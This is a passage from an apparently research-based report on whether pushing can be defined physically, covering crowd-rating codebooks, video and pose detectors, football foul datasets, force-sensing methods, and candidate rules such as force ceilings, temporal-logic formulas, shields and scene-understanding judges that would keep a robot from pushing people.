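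It is also doubtful whether a robot has beliefs and values. A defender of the definitions can reply that the definitions require only numbers that correctly predict the robot's choices. But different combinations of beliefs and values can predict the same choices, as they do for a single sweep of the arm. More runs rule out some of these combinations, but more than one may always remain.

An automatic barrier that swings down every ten minutes does the same thing whoever is standing under it. It makes no choices and has no intentions, but it can still push someone off their feet.

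## How well do observers and machines identify pushing from recordings?

People recognise pushes every day without deciding whether a push needs an agent or an intention. If they relied on forces and movement alone, their judgements would be a good guide to a physical definition. Crowd researchers have measured how often two people agree about who is pushing in a video, and the researchers' written instructions show what such judgements depend on.

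### A codebook for crowds

*Pushing and Non-pushing Forward Motion in Crowds* (Lügering, Üsten and Sieben, 2022) contains a codebook, a set of rules for classifying behaviour in overhead video of people moving toward an entrance or exit. A trained rater follows one person at a time and puts each second of their behaviour into one of four categories.

| Category | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Falling behind | moves more slowly than the crowd, keeps a distance, chats or looks around |
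| Just walking | goes with the flow and keeps their place in it |
| Mild pushing | closes gaps, overtakes, or presses on someone's back without much force |
| Strong pushing | makes gaps with hands and elbows, uses a shoulder as a plough, or pulls others backward |

Raters use six cues: arm and hand position, shoulder and head position, personal space, interaction with others, speed and acceleration, and attention to the exit. The person being rated doesn't have to show all six, so raters go by the most prominent behaviour.

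Some of this is far from the ordinary meaning of "push". Slipping through a gap to get ahead counts as pushing, even without touching anyone. Lügering and colleagues admit that this is debatable, but include it because filling gaps makes the crowd denser and gets people to the front sooner. Walking very close behind someone also counts, as "psychological pushing", and standing close to an acquaintance in order to hug them can count too. The push formula earlier in this report also classified a hug as a push, but in that case it was a mistake.

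Holding on to a barrier counts as just walking when people do it to steady themselves, and as mild pushing when they do it to stop others from overtaking. The grip and posture could be the same in both cases, so the rater has to judge why the person is holding on.

The codebook also distinguishes unintentional pushing, as in the stumble on the platform, from intentional pushing, in which people use their own energy to build up the forward pressure. This resembles identifying the pusher by the work done at the joints, but a ceiling camera cannot measure that work.

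In trial ratings, the raters noticed that some people sped up briefly because somebody had pushed them, or drifted into a gap by accident, and then went back to what they had been doing. They therefore decided to treat a change in behaviour as intentional only if it lasted at least two or three seconds. A deliberate shove can be much shorter, so someone who shoved once and then walked on calmly might stay in the "just walking" category throughout.

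### How often two raters agreed

Lügering and colleagues tested the codebook on a video of people squeezing through an L-shaped entrance. The experimenters had told everyone to get through with high motivation. Two raters independently rated 83 people and chose the same category 90.5 percent of the time across 5,717 seconds of behaviour.

Two raters who mostly choose "just walking" will often agree by luck, so researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

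$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the raters' observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if they had assigned the categories at random. The version for ordered categories counts confusing "falling behind" with "strong pushing" as a larger disagreement than confusing two neighbouring categories. The raters' alpha was 0.79, so they disagreed about a fifth as much as expected by chance. By convention, 0.80 is good, and values down to 0.67 are acceptable if there is a reason for them.

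These raters had unusual advantages, because they had helped write the codebook and had developed its categories together. One of them had already rated 43 of the people, and rated them again four and a half months later because the categories had become clearer. Where the two had seen the same behaviour but timed it differently, they aligned their ratings, which affected 60 seconds, or about 1 percent of the total. Successive seconds are also not independent, because a single disagreement about whether someone has started to push can count several times.

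Raters agreed less on harder material. *Psychological pushing propagation in crowds* (2023) applied the same system to 776 people in 14 videos, with up to nine people per square metre. Nobody had told the participants to push. They were asked to imagine going to a concert, and in half of the runs they were told that only those who got in early would stand near the stage. Two raters agreed on 75.6 percent of the ratings, with an alpha of 0.65. These figures cover all four categories, so agreement on whether someone was pushing at all may have been higher.

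In both studies, raters resolved disagreements by watching the scene again and settling on one rating. This is a reasonable way to produce data for further analysis, but it makes disputed seconds look as certain as the others, and a detector trained on the data learns the compromise ratings.

### Pushing or motivation?

During the trials, the raters began to worry that they were rating how motivated people looked instead of whether they were pushing. Most people in the high-motivation videos were visibly eager to reach the entrance, but not all of them pushed. Because attention to the exit is one of the six cues, a rater may put someone who leans forward and watches the exit in a pushing category even if that person hasn't pushed anyone.

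The raters judged each person against the surrounding crowd. They recommend watching the whole video once before rating anybody. Someone who hurries through a calm, slow crowd is probably pushing, but the same movement is just walking when everybody is hurrying. Pushing in this sense means gaining on other people, which a person's speed alone doesn't show.

So two people can move in exactly the same way and get different ratings. This looks like a counterexample to a physical definition, but a defender has an easy reply. If $v_i$ is the forward speed of person $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average speed of the people nearby, the difference is simply another signal:

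$$u_i(t) = v_i(t) - \bar v(t)$$

A formula can require $u_i$ to stay above some threshold for a few seconds. Judging speed in context only requires a recording that includes the crowd. But the person holding the barrier is a problem for a definition based on contact forces and movement alone, because even with the neighbours' movements included, the recording may not show whether that person wants to keep their balance or keep others back.

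Sieben and Postmes (2025), in *Behavioural repertoires in moving crowds*, had the same difficulty when they listed everything people did in four crowd experiments with 351 participants. They found they could not code the videos from visible behaviour alone, and had to use shared cultural knowledge to interpret it. For example, people may stand in a line by accident, or they may be queueing, and queues have norms about who goes first. Moving up behind the next person is part of queueing, yet the 2022 codebook would allow a rater to count closing a gap as mild pushing.

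A more recent definition is much closer to the physical one. *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* (Adrian, Amos and colleagues, 2025) contains entries for the field's main terms, agreed on by 65 contributors, including two of the codebook's authors. In its entry, pushing behaviour occurs when individuals "exert physical force on others within the crowd", for example with their hands, shoulders or forearms. Motives such as wanting to reach a place often drive the behaviour, but these motives are not part of the definition, and neither are gaps. The table compares the two definitions for some awkward cases, taking the glossary literally.

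| What the person does | 2022 codebook | 2025 glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Presses on the back of the person in front | pushing | pushing |
| Slips through a gap without touching anyone | pushing | not pushing |
| Flies into a neighbour after a push from behind | unintentional, so raters try to leave it out | pushing |
| Hugs an acquaintance | can count as mild pushing | pushing |

The table shows that a detector may score high against labels from the codebook and still be unable to find pushing in the glossary's sense. The glossary's contributors, though, were not trying to write a definition that a machine could apply, and they would surely not call a hug pushing.

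### Detecting pushing in a crowd

Rating one person takes at least five minutes, and sometimes fifteen, which is the main reason to automate the work. In *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Visualization Framework for Pushing Behavior Detection* (2022), Alia, Maree and Chraibi present what they believe was the first system for finding this kind of pushing in crowd videos.

The system first estimates optical flow, which is how far each point of the image has moved between two frames. A point that has moved $u$ pixels horizontally and $v$ pixels vertically has a displacement of $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$. The system turns these values into a picture in which colour shows direction and intensity shows speed. It then divides the picture into patches, for example six patches of about 1.7 by 1.7 metres for an entrance area of 5 by 3.4 metres. A neural network classifies each patch as pushing or non-pushing from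 12 frames, or about half a second of video. Finally, the system corrects labels that differ only briefly from those before or after them in the same patch.

The system was right 86 percent of the time using only movement as input, which is some evidence that pushing in a dense crowd usually has a visible pattern of motion. But a patch can contain several people, and the system doesn't identify which of them is pushing. The labels came from people who had watched the videos and counted the use of gaps as pushing.

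The system's 86 percent and the raters' 75.6 percent do not show that the system is better, because the raters chose among four categories for each person, while the system chooses between two for each patch. The system is also scored against a single set of labels, so it never has to match two people who disagree.

Xu, Üsten and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Machine Learning and Physics-based Modelling of Pedestrian Pushing Behaviours at Bottlenecks*, asked whether a person's surroundings predict when they will push. They used 299,825 rated moments from the concert experiments, 31 percent of which were rated as pushing. For each moment, a program used data about the person's neighbours, including their distances, speeds and how hard the raters judged them to be pushing, to predict whether the person would be pushing 1.6 seconds later.

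To score it, Xu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted pushes that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of actual pushes that the program predicts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.89 for non-pushing but only 0.62 for pushing. Adding each person's average rating over the whole run as an input raised the best score for pushing to 0.83, but this improvement is hard to interpret because the average includes the ratings that the program has to predict. The average would also be unavailable for a stranger who has just walked into view. The score of 0.62 is more informative, and it suggests that two people in similar surroundings often behave differently.

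### A push or normal movement?

Other systems look for one person shoving another in the street. Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, tried to do this with very little information. Their software finds the people in a surveillance video and estimates the positions of 17 points on each body. From these it calculates four angles between the shoulders and hips, to capture how far the torso tilts and the arms extend. If $B$ is the point where two body segments meet and $A$ and $C$ are their other ends, the angle is:

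$$\theta = \arccos\!\left(\frac{\vec{BA}\cdot\vec{BC}}{\lVert\vec{BA}\rVert\,\lVert\vec{BC}\rVert}\right)$$

A random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, then classifies the clip as a push or as normal movement. Aparicio Borjas and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 for a nearby camera and 0.72 for a distant one in a realistic surveillance position. The 0.98 doesn't quite match their detailed results. The last column below shows the precision calculated from the two columns before it, assuming half of the test clips are pushes.

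| Camera | Clips of pushes and of normal movement | Pushes it recognised | Normal movement it called a push | Resulting precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 45 and 45 | 92% | 9% | 0.91 |
| High up, medium distance | 21 and 21 | 75% | 0% | 1.00 |
| High up, far away | 44 and 44 | 78% | 31% | 0.72 |

The test sets were tiny. Aparicio Borjas and colleagues say they kept a tenth of the clips for testing, which would be at most nine per camera, but their reported percentages fit larger sets of about 23, 11 and 22 clips. Even with sets that size, one clip could change a result by several percentage points. For the distant camera, the percentages match a set of nine pushes and 13 clips of normal movement. If those counts are right, the system correctly flagged seven pushes and wrongly flagged four clips of normal movement, so its precision for pushes was 0.64.

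Precision also depends on how common pushes are. Suppose the distant camera films 1,000 clips and one contains a push. At the rates in the table, the system would probably catch the push but also raise about 310 false alarms. Over many such sets of clips, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

A more basic limitation is that the system has only two labels for clips, "pushing" and "normal movement". The paper's introduction says that a detector has to distinguish accidental bumping in a crowd from aggression, but there is no separate label for bumping, or for a hug, a stumble or somebody catching a person who is about to fall. The last three can all involve outstretched arms and tilted bodies, so a system that separates pushes from people walking past each other could easily classify them as pushes.

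Aparicio Borjas and colleagues describe posture as among the "robust indicators of aggressive intent", but to support that they would need to compare aggressive pushes with friendly or accidental ones that look similar. They also don't say whether the people in the clips were acting, which matters because someone asked to push for a camera may use their arms more obviously than someone in a real quarrel.

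### Pushing among football fouls

Football is a harder test because most of the alternatives to pushing are also forceful contacts. *VARS* (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,901 incidents from 500 professional matches. The referee on the pitch had given a foul for each incident, and each has at least two camera views. A professional referee with experience of more than 300 official matches labelled every incident, using all the views at any speed.

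The eight types of foul include some similar to this report's three act types. Pushing is one of the eight, elbowing is a way of striking, and holding, which means contact that impedes an opponent's movement, is a kind of restraint. Pushing is defined as "using the upper body to push an opponent away", which specifies the part of the body but otherwise relies on the reader knowing what a push is. An experienced referee was able to label the incidents using this definition. But because only one person labelled them, the data don't show whether another referee would have distinguished pushing from holding in the same way.

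The referee labelled the type of act in each incident and judged separately whether it broke the rules. Of the incidents he labelled as pushing, he thought the referee on the pitch had been right to give a foul in 84 percent. For football, at least, identifying a push is a different task from identifying a forbidden one.

In 2023, the best system that Held and colleagues tested named the type of football foul correctly 47 percent of the time. It often confused holding, pushing and elbowing, which involve similar arm movements. It also confused tackles with dives, in which a player falls over to pretend that an opponent fouled him. As with a stage fight, a camera can't measure how hard the two players touched. An improved version reached 50 percent (Held, Cioppa and colleagues, 2024, *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football*).

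The latest competition on these fouls took place in 2025. Giancola, Cioppa and colleagues (2025), in *SoccerNet 2025 Challenges Results*, give both plain accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares that a system gets right for each of the $N$ types:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{correct answers for type } i}{\text{incidents of type } i}$$

The difference between accuracy and balanced accuracy is important because some types of foul are much more common than others. A system that labelled every foul a standing tackle would be right about 44 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 12.5 percent. The winning entry had an accuracy of 53 percent on the type of foul and a balanced accuracy of 48 percent. Another entry had the highest accuracy, 62 percent, but a balanced accuracy of only 43 percent.

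The published results contain no separate figure for pushing, and the overall figures reveal little about it. Only 2.9 percent of the incidents in the collection are pushes, so a system that missed every one could still reach about 97 percent accuracy and up to 87.5 percent balanced accuracy. *SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results* (Cioppa, Giancola and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks for the following year, none of which is recognising fouls, so the competition has not tested newer models on this problem.

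These scores are much lower than those of the street and crowd detectors, but this doesn't mean that football pushes are less physical. The system has to choose between eight types instead of two, and it gets less footage than the referee did. He watched five-second clips, while the 2023 system used 16 frames from a single second. On incidents with two replays, accuracy rose from 31 percent with the main camera alone to 57 percent with all three views. Spreading the 16 frames over a longer period made the results worse. Held and colleagues think this is because most of the useful information is close to the moment of contact, but the frames were also further apart, so the system may have missed fast movements.

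Experts also disagree about which fouls are alike. In *SoccerNet-FoulRet*, Jacobus, Sait and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of fouls in which one could serve as a precedent for judging the other. In their example, two tackles had identical mechanics, but one stopped a likely goal and led to a penalty, while the other happened in midfield and led to a free kick. Two of the researchers judged 502 pairs and agreed on 67 percent. They would have agreed on about 57 percent by chance, so their score on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24. Judging whether one foul is a relevant precedent for another is harder than judging whether something is a push.

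### Sorting touches by force

None of these systems measures contact force, but a robot with force sensors in its arm or skin does so whenever somebody touches it. Engineers may want the robot to stop after an accidental collision but give way when a person deliberately guides its arm, so it would be useful to distinguish the two using force alone.

One possibility is to look at the frequencies in the signal, as the robot that placed a glass on a table did to detect contact. Suppose that the force rises and falls once, in the shape of half a sine wave lasting $T$ seconds. Nearly all of its energy is then at frequencies below

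$$f_0 = \frac{1.5}{T}$$

$f_0$ is 100 hertz (cycles per second) for a palm strike of 0.015 seconds and about 2 hertz for a push of 0.69 seconds, the average duration at Jülich. Real force curves are less regular, but the difference is large enough that a simple filter could separate most sudden impacts from most steady pushes.

Whether this also separates accidental from deliberate touches depends on how people touch the robot. If volunteers guided the arm by hand for the "deliberate" recordings and the arm ran into them for the "accidental" ones, the first kind of contact would be slow and the second sudden. A classifier could then be right nearly every time by telling slow contact from sudden contact. But it would call a deliberate slap an accident, and it would call the contact deliberate if someone lost their balance and leaned on the arm. A neural network trained on the same recordings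 could make the same mistakes, because the recordings would include no sudden deliberate touches or slow accidental ones.

This approach is better suited to gestures such as hitting, slapping and pressing, because their names describe the contact itself. A person told to "press" has to produce roughly the pattern the word stands for. Duration should separate a press from a slap, as it separates pushing from hitting in Goldschmidt and Zwarts's definitions. A slap and a punch are both brief, but a sensor with many cells could distinguish a flat palm from a fist by the area it covers. The word "deliberate" doesn't limit the contact in this way, since people can press, slap or punch deliberately or by accident.

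### What a high accuracy leaves open

If pushing fails the identical-recordings test, no detector can be perfect, but one can come very close. Suppose that a share $q$ of all recordings belong to pairs that are identical in every signal, with one push and one non-push in each pair. Any detector gets one recording in each pair wrong, so the highest accuracy it can reach is:

$$A_{\max} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

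If 2 percent of recordings belong to such pairs, a detector can still be right 99 percent of the time. It can be right every time if the test set contains no such pairs. Test sets of acted examples usually won't contain any, because an experimenter who asks for pushes gets typical pushes, and people told to walk past each other rarely catch someone who is falling.

High accuracy on such examples shows that typical pushes have a typical shape. Four angles between the shoulders and hips were enough to recognise most pushes in front of a nearby camera. But the labels did not come from the shape. When people acted on instructions, the instructions determined which clips were labelled as pushes. In the crowd and football videos, the labels came from judges who had seen the rest of the scene and knew what people in a crowd or a match usually try to do.

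The detectors' mistakes don't refute a physical definition either, because a distant camera loses details that a better recording would contain, and some of the labels may be wrong. To test the definition, researchers would need to stage matched pairs of events. For example, they could record a volunteer shoving a padded dummy, then record a machine moving the volunteer's relaxed arms along the same path and with the same force on the dummy. Some judges would see only the hands and the dummy, while others would also see the machine. If only the second group said the volunteer hadn't pushed the dummy, their answers would depend on something other than the force and movement at the point of contact.

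## How could a rule against pushing people be written for a robot?

A rule for a robot can avoid defining pushing by restricting something that usually accompanies it, such as a large contact force. Every such substitute misclassifies some actions, so the rule's author has to decide which errors are acceptable. Three cases show how these substitutes differ. In each, a humanoid robot's hands press on a person's chest.

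In the shove, the robot drives a standing person back a step. The contact lasts 0.7 seconds and the force peaks at 120 N, as in the earlier robustness example. In the knock, the robot is standing with its arms out in front when somebody else runs into it from behind, and its hands exert exactly the same force on the person in front of it. In the catch, a 75 kg person is toppling forward, and the robot stops the fall and presses them upright. A sensible rule would forbid the shove, allow the catch, and not count the knock as a violation, because the robot did nothing it could have avoided.

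### Shielding

Many robots run on learned controllers, and nobody can inspect such a controller and confirm that it will always obey a rule. Shielding adds a separate checker between the controller and the motors. For each command the controller outputs, the checker computes whether the robot could still satisfy a given formula afterwards, and if it couldn't, the checker blocks the command or replaces it with a permitted one. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) applies shielding with STL formulas in simulation, using a method that keeps the formula satisfied even while the controller is learning by trial and error.

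A shield must always permit at least one action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a shield as a function $\Gamma(\xi, m)$, which takes the current observation $\xi$ and the shield's memory $m$ and returns the set of permitted actions. The shield is non-blocking if this set contains at least one action at the start and every permitted action leads only to situations where the set is again non-empty.

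It is hard to make a shield non-blocking when someone can knock the robot into another person. Suppose the formula forbids pressing on anyone with more than 30 N. Once somebody has run into the robot, there may be no command that keeps the force below 30 N. To ensure that a permitted command always exists, the shield would have to stop the robot from ever standing close to one person where another might run into it. In a busy station, that would keep the robot away from everybody.

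The earlier push formula also can only be evaluated a full second after the pressing starts, when the person has already moved. A shield therefore has to predict how far a command will move someone, and its decisions are only as good as that prediction.

### A ceiling on contact force

Industry already has a rule about robots touching people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force and pressure that a robot may exert on each part of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists some of the force limits:

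| Body region | Force limit |
|---|---|
| Face | 65 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N |
| Chest | 140 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 N |

These limits concern pain and injury, not pushing. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them largely to a University of Mainz study, which measured the point at which slowly applied pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. The specification at least doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the limits unchanged.

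In a worked example with a limit of 140 N, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) allows 280 N for the first half second after impact and 140 N from then on. This translates into STL, with $T$ as the length of the recording:

$$\Box_{[0,T]}(F \le 280)\;\wedge\;\Box_{[0,T-0.5]}\big(\Box_{[0,0.5]}(F > 0) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0.5,0.5]}(F \le 140)\big)$$

A simple rule could limit the force to 280 N, and to 140 N once contact has continued for half a second without a break. But if a robot briefly pins someone's hand, either limit could apply. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, points out that one of the specification's definitions of sustained contact requires only that the body part is trapped, while another also requires the contact to last.

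The ceiling allows both the shove, which peaks at 120 N, and the knock, which involves the same forces. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the specification covers "intentional or incidental contact".

The catch is where the ceiling does harm. Suppose the person topples like a rigid pole, with their centre of mass 1 metre above the ankles, and the robot presses at a height of 1.3 metres. The force needed just to hold them at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical is:

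$$F = \frac{m g\,l \sin\theta}{h} = \frac{75 \times 9.81 \times 1 \times \sin\theta}{1.3}$$

Holding a leaning person still takes about 98 N at 10 degrees and 194 N at 20 degrees. Catching a falling person takes more force, because the robot also has to slow them down. By this estimate, the robot can catch someone at 10 degrees within the limits, but at 20 degrees even a steady 280 N would not stop the fall. The force limit therefore allows the robot to shove a person who is standing safely but forbids it to use the force needed to catch someone who has already tipped to 20 degrees.

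Engineers can also convert the ceiling into a speed limit, which a robot can obey before it touches anyone. Zanella and colleagues model the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them. The force stays below $F_{\max}$ if they meet at no more than:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and a moving mass of 40 kg. If 20 kg of the robot takes part in the collision, the speed limit for a brief contact is about 0.49 metres per second. A harder knock that threw the robot forward at 1 metre per second would produce about 580 N, exceeding the force limit even though the robot issued no command to move. The formula uses relative speed, so a person who runs into a parked robot can also exceed the limit. Zanella and colleagues ask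 what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" in that case.

The revised standard would not cover the robot in these examples. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that it excludes medical robots, service robots that interact with the public, and consumer products for the home. A rule against pushing would matter most for those robots.

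### A formula that includes the robot's own commands

The shove and the knock produce the same force but come from different commands. Many robots that touch people use impedance control, which Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, describe as making the robot behave like a spring and damper. If we leave out the damper, the force on the hand depends on how far the hand's actual position $x$ is from its target position $x_d$:

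$$F = k\,(x_d - x)$$

With a stiffness of 400 N per metre, a 30 cm gap between the hand and its target produces 120 N. In the shove, the controller moves the target forward until it is 30 cm beyond the hand. In the knock, the target stays fixed relative to the robot's shoulder, and the collision presses the hand back 30 cm.

Let $c$ be how far the commands have moved the target toward the person in the last second, measured from the shoulder. Adding it to the push formula gives this ban:

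$$\neg\Diamond_{[0,10]}\big(\Box_{[0,0.2]}(F \ge 30)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[0.2,0.2]}(c \ge 0.1)\;\wedge\;\Diamond_{[1,1]}(d \ge 0.1)\big)$$

The ban forbids a robot from shoving a person but does not forbid it from knocking into one. The robot's commands, like a person's nerve signals, go beyond contact force and movement, but a robot can log them.

The formula also misses a robot that walks into someone with its arms locked, because its hands never move relative to its shoulders. To cover this case, the formula has to include commands to the legs. But a robot that has been knocked off balance may step forward to avoid falling, and if it bumps into someone, a formula that includes the legs could count that as a push. Few people would want to forbid this, just as few would want to forbid the man on the platform from putting out his hands to break his fall.

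The command formula forbids the robot from catching a falling person, because the robot moves its hands forward against the person and presses them upright. An exception could allow the robot to push anyone who was moving toward its hands when the contact began, but that exception would also let the robot stop someone who was walking past and push them back two steps.

The commands also don't show what a push was for. The two robots that swept a person aside while reaching for a box could have sent the same commands to their motors, even though only one intended to move the person.

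### A comparison with doing nothing

A simulator can estimate what would happen if the robot did nothing. Let $x_{\text{act}}$ be the person's predicted position one second after the planned action begins, and $x_{\text{wait}}$ their predicted position if the robot does nothing. The rule forbids an action if it would make a difference of at least 10 cm:

$$|\,x_{\text{act}} - x_{\text{wait}}\,| \ge 0.1$$

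This is a condition on two possible runs, so it is a hyperproperty, and no STL formula over a single recording can replace it. It forbids the shove, which moves a person who would have stayed in place, and allows the knock, because the robot does nothing in either run. But it also forbids the catch, because without the robot the person would be on or near the floor a second later.

The comparison therefore needs to include what happens to the person as well as where they end up. The rule could forbid an action only if it moves the person by 10 cm or more and $r_{\text{act}} \ge r_{\text{wait}}$, where $r$ is the predicted risk of injury. This version allows the catch, but it also allows shoving someone out of the way of a falling shelf, which is plainly a push. That is acceptable for a rule of conduct, but it shows that the rule is no longer a test of whether an action is a push.

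Current models have some ability to make such comparisons in words. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 319 written scenarios based on reports from hospital emergency departments, each with a possible action. In one, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth, and the action is to alert his grandmother. Three leading models identified the most likely injury 92 percent of the time on average. They were worse at predicting what an action would change. The best scores were 74 percent for its effect on safety and 66 percent for the severity of the likely injury afterwards. These models are more than a year old, and the test used multiple-choice questions instead of simulated bodies.

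A physical simulator has the opposite weakness. It can calculate forces exactly but depends on a model of how people respond. The pendulum model described earlier overestimates how strong a push people can absorb without stepping, so a rule based on it would allow some pushes that make people step.

"Doing nothing" also has no clear meaning for a humanoid. If its motors switch off, it may collapse onto the person. If it holds its posture, its stiff arms will make the knock worse than relaxed arms would. The definition matters most when the robot is already supporting somebody. The rule can forbid letting go if doing nothing means continuing to hold them, but if it means letting go, the rule compares continued support with a fall.

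### A judge that understands the scene

People can tell a shove from a catch without calculating anything, so a rule could say "don't push people" and let a judge apply it. In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of programming a robot with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws because the laws "are in English". Models that process language and images have since removed that obstacle.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests sets of rules in ordinary language, called constitutions. A model receives the rules along with an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and decides whether the instruction breaks the rules. With the best constitution, its answers matched human judgements of what was undesirable 84.3 percent of the time. Automatically revising the wording of another constitution raised its score from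 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

The test partly suits a rule against pushing, because the same instruction can be acceptable in one situation and not in another. For example, grasping a chainsaw to cut a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler. However, the model evaluates a written instruction before the robot moves, so it may miss a robot that shoves someone while following a harmless instruction such as "fetch the box".

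Models are less reliable when they have to apply limits to images. Jindal and colleagues gave them rules about a robot's own body, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The answers broke the rules in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model.

A judge can also serve as the checker in a shield. In *HazardArena* (2026), a fairly small model decides whether each of a robot's planned actions may go ahead. Given both the image and a description of the action, it blocked 87 percent of the unsafe scenarios and 15 percent of the safe ones. Given only the description, it blocked every unsafe scenario but also 30 percent of the safe ones, and given only the image, it blocked every scenario, safe or unsafe.

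Recognising contact is even harder. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) showed three models short simulated clips of a robot near a person and asked whether the robot was touching the person, touching something else or moving safely. The best average F1 score across these three answers was 56 percent, compared with 74 percent for one human expert who saw the same clips. Across all the tests, the models recognised an average of only 39 percent of collisions with a person. The expert also had trouble, mainly when the robot touched furniture, because a light contact leaves no visible trace and no camera showed the robot's whole body. A judge that relies on cameras would therefore benefit from force sensors.

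The newest systems are faster and more cautious. Hansen and Xu report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) that Google's model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new test of whether the model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when uncertain. But stopping near people prevents the catch as well as the shove. The model's average error in locating key moments in a video is also 0.96 seconds, which is longer than the whole shove. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

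A judge that understood the scene would forbid the shove, allow the catch and not blame the robot for the knock. Asking a human would give the most trustworthy answer, but it would often come too late. A person who starts out leaning 3 degrees topples to 20 degrees in about 0.8 seconds. People would have to decide in advance what the robot may do in emergencies like this.

### When force on a person is the service

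Some robots are supposed to move people. Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, had a humanoid on wheels accompany 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a 10-metre path in a hospital, at up to half a metre per second. An experimenter walked behind and steered the robot by remote control. Each participant walked with it in four ways:

| Type of contact | Median force | Average rating out of 10 |
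|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 N | 8.6 |
| Hand on the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 8.5 |
| Linked arms | 5.9 N | 7.4 |
| Forearm resting on the robot's forearm | 14.3 N | 8.9 |

Leven and colleagues calculated the forces from the torques in the robot's joints, using data from 16 participants. The highest force was about 20 N. They calculated 1.2 N when there was no contact, which gives an idea of the error. They report the force of the person on the robot, which equals the force of the robot on the person. The participants preferred the contact with the most force, although they liked walking without contact almost as much.

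The force ceiling easily allows all of this. The command formula also allows it, but only because its threshold is 30 N. A threshold low enough to include gentle pushes could also forbid guiding. Every participant could walk unaided, and Leven and colleagues suggest that the participants treated the robot more as a companion than as a support. If the robot steered a frailer person with 40 N on the back, the command formula could count that as pushing.

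Comparing the robot's action with doing nothing gives the wrong answer even at 6 N. If the robot had stayed where it was, the participants would presumably have waited beside it, so its action moved them several metres without making them safer. The rule would need an exception for people who have agreed to be guided, but a simulator of bodies cannot predict agreement.

The table shows what each rule does in the four cases. The last row assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

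| Rule | Shove | Knock | Catch at 20 degrees | Guiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force ceiling | allows | allows | **forbids** | allows |
| Command formula | forbids | allows | **forbids** | allows |
| Comparison with doing nothing, including injury risk | forbids | allows | allows | **forbids** |
| Judge that understands the scene | forbids | allows | allows | allows |

The force ceiling also gets the shove wrong, by allowing it.

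### Can a robot measure the forces?

All these rules work better if the robot knows where and how hard it is pressing. Covering a humanoid in force sensors is expensive, so in *SixthSense*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate contact forces from signals the robot already has, namely the positions, speeds and torques of its joints and the motion of its body. They trained a neural network on 90,000 simulated contacts, adjusted it with 24 recordings from a real Unitree G1 humanoid, and tested it on 288 more. In these recordings, the robot stood still while somebody used a rod to press on a force sensor mounted on its body.

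The system detected 87 percent of the contacts and reported a contact in fewer than 1 percent of the moments without one. Its estimate of the average force was off by 4.6 N. That error is small enough for a threshold of 30 N or a ceiling of 140 N, but it is a large share of the 6 to 14 N involved in guiding. The system identified the correct part of the robot's body for 67 percent of the contacts it detected.

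Some errors about where a contact occurred can't be corrected using these signals. Different contacts can have the same effect on the joints, so the network can produce several possible answers instead of one. For one contact at the elbow, 58 percent of its samples placed the contact at the elbow, 37 percent at the shoulder and 5 percent at the wrist. The identical-recordings test applies here to where a force acts instead of what kind of act it belongs to.

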